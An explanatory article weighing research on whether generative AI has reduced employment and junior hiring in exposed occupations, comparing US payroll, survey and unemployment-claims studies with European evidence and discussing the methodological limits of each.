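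The two sides are closer on timing than the headlines suggest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier declines probably had other causes. The 19% figure covers the whole period since November 2022, so part of it probably has nothing to do with AI.

Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and firms may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used online professional profiles and job postings to study the share of new hires who are junior. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' description of the results, the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for remote work.

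Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP sample and got the opposite result. With both AI exposure and remote work included, one standard deviation more AI exposure went with a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the junior share of hires between 2019 and 2025, while remote work no longer had a negative effect. One team defines "junior" by the seniority of the role and the other by age, which may partly explain the different results. Starting from 2019 also makes the AI explanation look stronger, because the same estimate for 2018 was already 0.6 points below 2019. Better evidence against the remote-work explanation comes from occupations that people mostly can't do at home, including exposed ones such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers' employment has grown more slowly in the more exposed of these occupations too.

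Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the estimate, from about −18 points to −9. No other single control has nearly as much effect, and this result can be interpreted in two opposite ways.

Education could be a confounder, correlated with AI exposure and harmful to employment for reasons unrelated to AI. If students who took part of their degree online during the pandemic learned less, and employers became warier of new graduates, hiring would fall in occupations that require degrees, which also tend to be exposed, even if nobody used AI. In that case, the smaller estimate would be the better one.

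But if language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, they will most affect the occupations that hire people for that knowledge. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would then remove much of the effect that the researchers want to measure, and the larger estimate would be closer to the truth.

The effect of AI is hard to separate from that of poorly prepared graduates, because more exposed occupations also tend to employ more graduates. In the least exposed quintile, graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation's workforce, so it contains nothing comparable to accounting or law. Occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees offer a partial test. Among these, employment of young workers has still fallen in the most exposed occupations and grown in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Poorly prepared graduates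 therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Frank and colleagues used millions of university syllabi to measure how much of each graduate's education covered material that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates who had studied more of this material found their first job sooner, and earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. These results don't fit well with the idea that AI devalues textbook knowledge, but the analysis leaves out anyone who found no job within three years, and the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier.

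## Why do economy-wide studies find so little disruption?

Economy-wide studies find little disruption mainly because the workers who have clearly lost ground are a small part of the workforce. Even a steep fall in hiring of young people in exposed occupations barely changes the national totals. But the sources also disagree about how far young workers have fallen behind, and the group's small size doesn't explain that disagreement.

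The best-known study of the whole US workforce is *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, which Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee published through the Budget Lab at Yale in October 2025. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS) to track the share of all workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share in the most exposed occupations should have shrunk. Their summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, reports that this share had stayed remarkably steady.

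### How the Yale researchers measured disruption

To measure how fast the occupational mix was changing, the researchers used a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share:

D = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

Here is an invented economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Old share | New share | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
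| Carers | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Builders | 20% | 21% | 1 point |

The changes add up to 8 points. The index is half that, 4, because each point that one occupation loses is gained by another and so is counted twice. This means 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

The index doesn't show which occupations gained share and which lost it. It would also be 4 if office workers' share had risen by four points and the other occupations' combined share had fallen by four. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero, so it needs to be read alongside the unemployment figures.

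Gimbel and colleagues compared the index with its path after computers and the internet arrived. The mix has changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release, but the faster change began before it. This is only mildly reassuring, because computers and the internet took decades to transform work, so a slow start is weak evidence about where AI will lead.

The researchers also checked whether a growing share of unemployed people came from exposed occupations, and found no such trend. However, the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so this result leaves out graduates who have never had a job. It also leaves out freelance writers who have lost half their clients, because the survey still counts them as employed.

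Another test compared the occupations of recent graduates with those of slightly older ones. If AI were closing off entry-level jobs, the two groups' occupations should become less alike. Any divergence was small, and the researchers could not tell whether it came from AI or from a weak labour market.

Gimbel and colleagues acknowledge these limits, saying their method could miss a small fire on the stove but would detect a burning house. The Budget Lab repeats the analysis regularly in *Tracking the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. The October 14, 2026 update still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

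### Why the payroll decline hardly shows in the totals

The Yale result and the Stanford payroll result can both be true. In November 2022, the two most exposed quintiles accounted for 57% of the jobs held by 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample. By June 2026, those quintiles had lost 11% of these jobs, or about 6% of all jobs in the age group (0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.06). This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss is roughly half a percent of total employment over three and a half years.

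Growth in the less exposed quintiles reduced the net loss to about 2% of the age group's employment, or less than 0.2% of total employment. Even measured against employment that had kept pace, the shortfall is only a little over 1% of the sample.

The effect on the dissimilarity index would be just as small. The share of young workers in the two most exposed quintiles fell from 57% to about 52%. Because young workers make up a tenth of the workforce, that five-point drop is only half a point across the whole workforce, and ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread displacement as the first of their six findings.

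A large number of missing jobs can also amount to a modest change in the mix of jobs across the economy. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to around 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Total payroll employment was roughly 155 million at the start of that period, so these changes lowered the white-collar share by about one percentage point. The institute's researchers think employers are hiring less rather than laying people off, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

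### Where the surveys and the payroll records conflict

Small sample sizes can't explain every difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey (ACS). The table shows how much employment growth among the youngest workers differed between the quintiles most and least exposed to AI from 2022 to 2024.

| Sector | ADP sample | ACS (95% interval) |
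|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points (+10.4 to +38.6) |

The overall gap in the American Community Survey (ACS) is a sixth the size of the other source's −13.2. The ACS interval includes zero and is far from −13.2, so sampling error in the survey alone can't explain the difference. The two sources nearly match in professional, information and financial services. Most of the difference comes from schools, hospitals and government, where the ACS shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

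Brynjolfsson and colleagues restricted the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match the ADP sample, but the gap hardly changed. Removing the survey's weights matters more. It doubles the overall ACS gap to −4.7 points, though that is still only about a third of the gap in the payroll data. In 2024 the Census Bureau substantially revised the population estimates behind the weights, largely because it had a better method for estimating immigration. It advised users to compare percentages rather than totals where possible, but the payroll comparison depends on totals.

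Some of the remainder may arise because the firms in the ADP sample are larger than average. If a graduate joins a small firm outside the sample instead of a large bank in it, the payroll data show a lost job, but the economy hasn't lost one. The 19% shortfall therefore can't be assumed to hold for all young Americans in exposed occupations. The evidence for a decline in white-collar industries is stronger, because it appears in two very different sources. However, the ACS comparison stops in 2024, and the gap in the ADP sample has grown since.

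The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) provides another check using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on employers' administrative records and cover far more of the economy than one payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker also found fewer young people entering work in exposed industries, and only a limited role for interest rates. But these records classify workers by industry, not occupation, so a hospital's receptionists and surgeons get the same exposure score. Tucker's results support the direction of the payroll finding but don't confirm its size, and they too show some divergence before ChatGPT.

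### Are new graduates struggling to find work?

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, new graduates should be among the first to notice. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the CPS to look for a rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They thought this might be the first summer when workplace AI was common enough to have a detectable effect.

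Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. They then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by almost two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

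The study compares 2026 with the previous four years. This is a good way to test whether 2026 was suddenly worse for graduates, but it could miss damage AI has done since 2022. If AI had already made 2024 and 2025 worse, including those years in the baseline would make 2026 look normal.

The unemployment rate also misses graduates who take worse jobs. An accounting graduate working in a shop, for example, counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examined graduates by major and found that those from the most AI-exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Data on all graduates can hide even the fall in employment. If the most exposed majors produced a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall among them would lower employment among all graduates by only one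 point, which a household survey could easily miss.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar split between unemployment and hiring within the CPS itself. They scored each occupation's exposure by combining what language models can do with what people already use Claude for at work. Unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed occupations. But 22-to-25-year-olds were starting jobs in those occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, relative to less exposed ones. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and older workers show no such decline.

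### Fewer hires, but fewer departures too

In France, employers have cut the hiring of young people sharply without an obvious fall in total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main figures for people aged 21 to 29, comparing March 2026 with November 2022:

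| Change among 21-to-29-year-olds | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hires on permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Endings of permanent contracts | −23% | −6% |

Hiring in the most exposed occupations is down by about 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But a fall in hiring does not necessarily shrink the workforce. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and replaces the 20 who leave each year. If only 15 leave one year and it replaces them all, hiring falls by a quarter but the firm still has 100 employees.

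The French figures look rather like this, since contract endings have fallen almost as much as hires. People may be staying because other firms have stopped hiring, or firms may be hiring less because fewer people leave. Either way, the jobs still exist, but there are fewer openings for newcomers. A study from Örebro University and the research institute Ratio reached a similar conclusion for Sweden. The university's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a change mainly in who gets jobs, with employment rising among older workers, and attributes the overall decline in job advertisements mostly to a weaker economy.

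*AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers in Norway used three methods and found no evidence that young workers in exposed occupations were especially vulnerable. If use alone determined the effect on jobs, Norway should be among the first places to show one, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average.

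*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks layoffs in California by matching unemployment insurance claims to AI exposure. It finds no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026, and their share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. But claims rose after ChatGPT's release, and have stayed high, among college-educated workers in exposed occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries.

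This seems to contradict the payroll study, in which separations of young workers fell, but a drop in quits could have outweighed a rise in layoffs. The Californian claims also cover all ages, and many technology firms in the state cut staff after the pandemic. The September 2026 update shows no sign of an acceleration, as the three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4% or 9.1%, depending on the exposure measure.

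### Why comparing firms that adopt AI doesn't settle the question

An obvious improvement on exposure scores is to compare firms or workers that use AI with those that don't. Such studies disagree.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) uses CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to build AI into its work. According to the website AI World, junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. The slowdown began remarkably soon after ChatGPT's release. Firms that recruit AI specialists are probably also more likely to be technology firms that had hired too many juniors during the pandemic.

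*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Using chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. The data end in 2024, before AI agents became common at work. Comparisons between existing workers also provide little evidence about applicants who were not hired. The French study is closer to the Danish result. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

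Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing work by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, point to several problems with comparisons of this kind. The most basic is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A fast-growing company may adopt AI because it can't recruit quickly enough, which makes the technology appear to create jobs. If a struggling company adopts it to cut costs, AI may appear to have caused job cuts that would have happened anyway.

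Adoption is also hard to observe. A firm that never advertised for an AI integrator may have hundreds of employees using ChatGPT, so the comparison group contains users too. A bank that expects AI to handle routine analysis in two years may stop hiring junior analysts now, before any record shows that it uses AI. The decline in hiring would then appear to predate adoption and count as evidence that AI didn't cause it.

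Competition between firms can even make a net job loss look like a gain. Suppose two translation agencies each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, lowers its prices, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 80. A difference-in-differences estimate would show AI adding 30 jobs at the adopter, although the two agencies together have lost 10.

Better data would help with some of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequently updated records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. These would show whether the young people missing from the ADP sample have found similar work elsewhere. Researchers would also need to know which firms use AI and for what. ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous, so researchers can't match them to outside data on AI adoption. Gimbel and colleagues want all the major AI companies to release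 usage data for both individuals and businesses.

Even complete records would show only that AI use and job losses are correlated. To tell whether AI caused the losses, researchers need some firms to get AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their business prospects, for example because a supplier introduces a tool to its customers in random order. They would then have to follow hiring at those firms and their competitors to identify jobs that AI merely moves from one employer to another.
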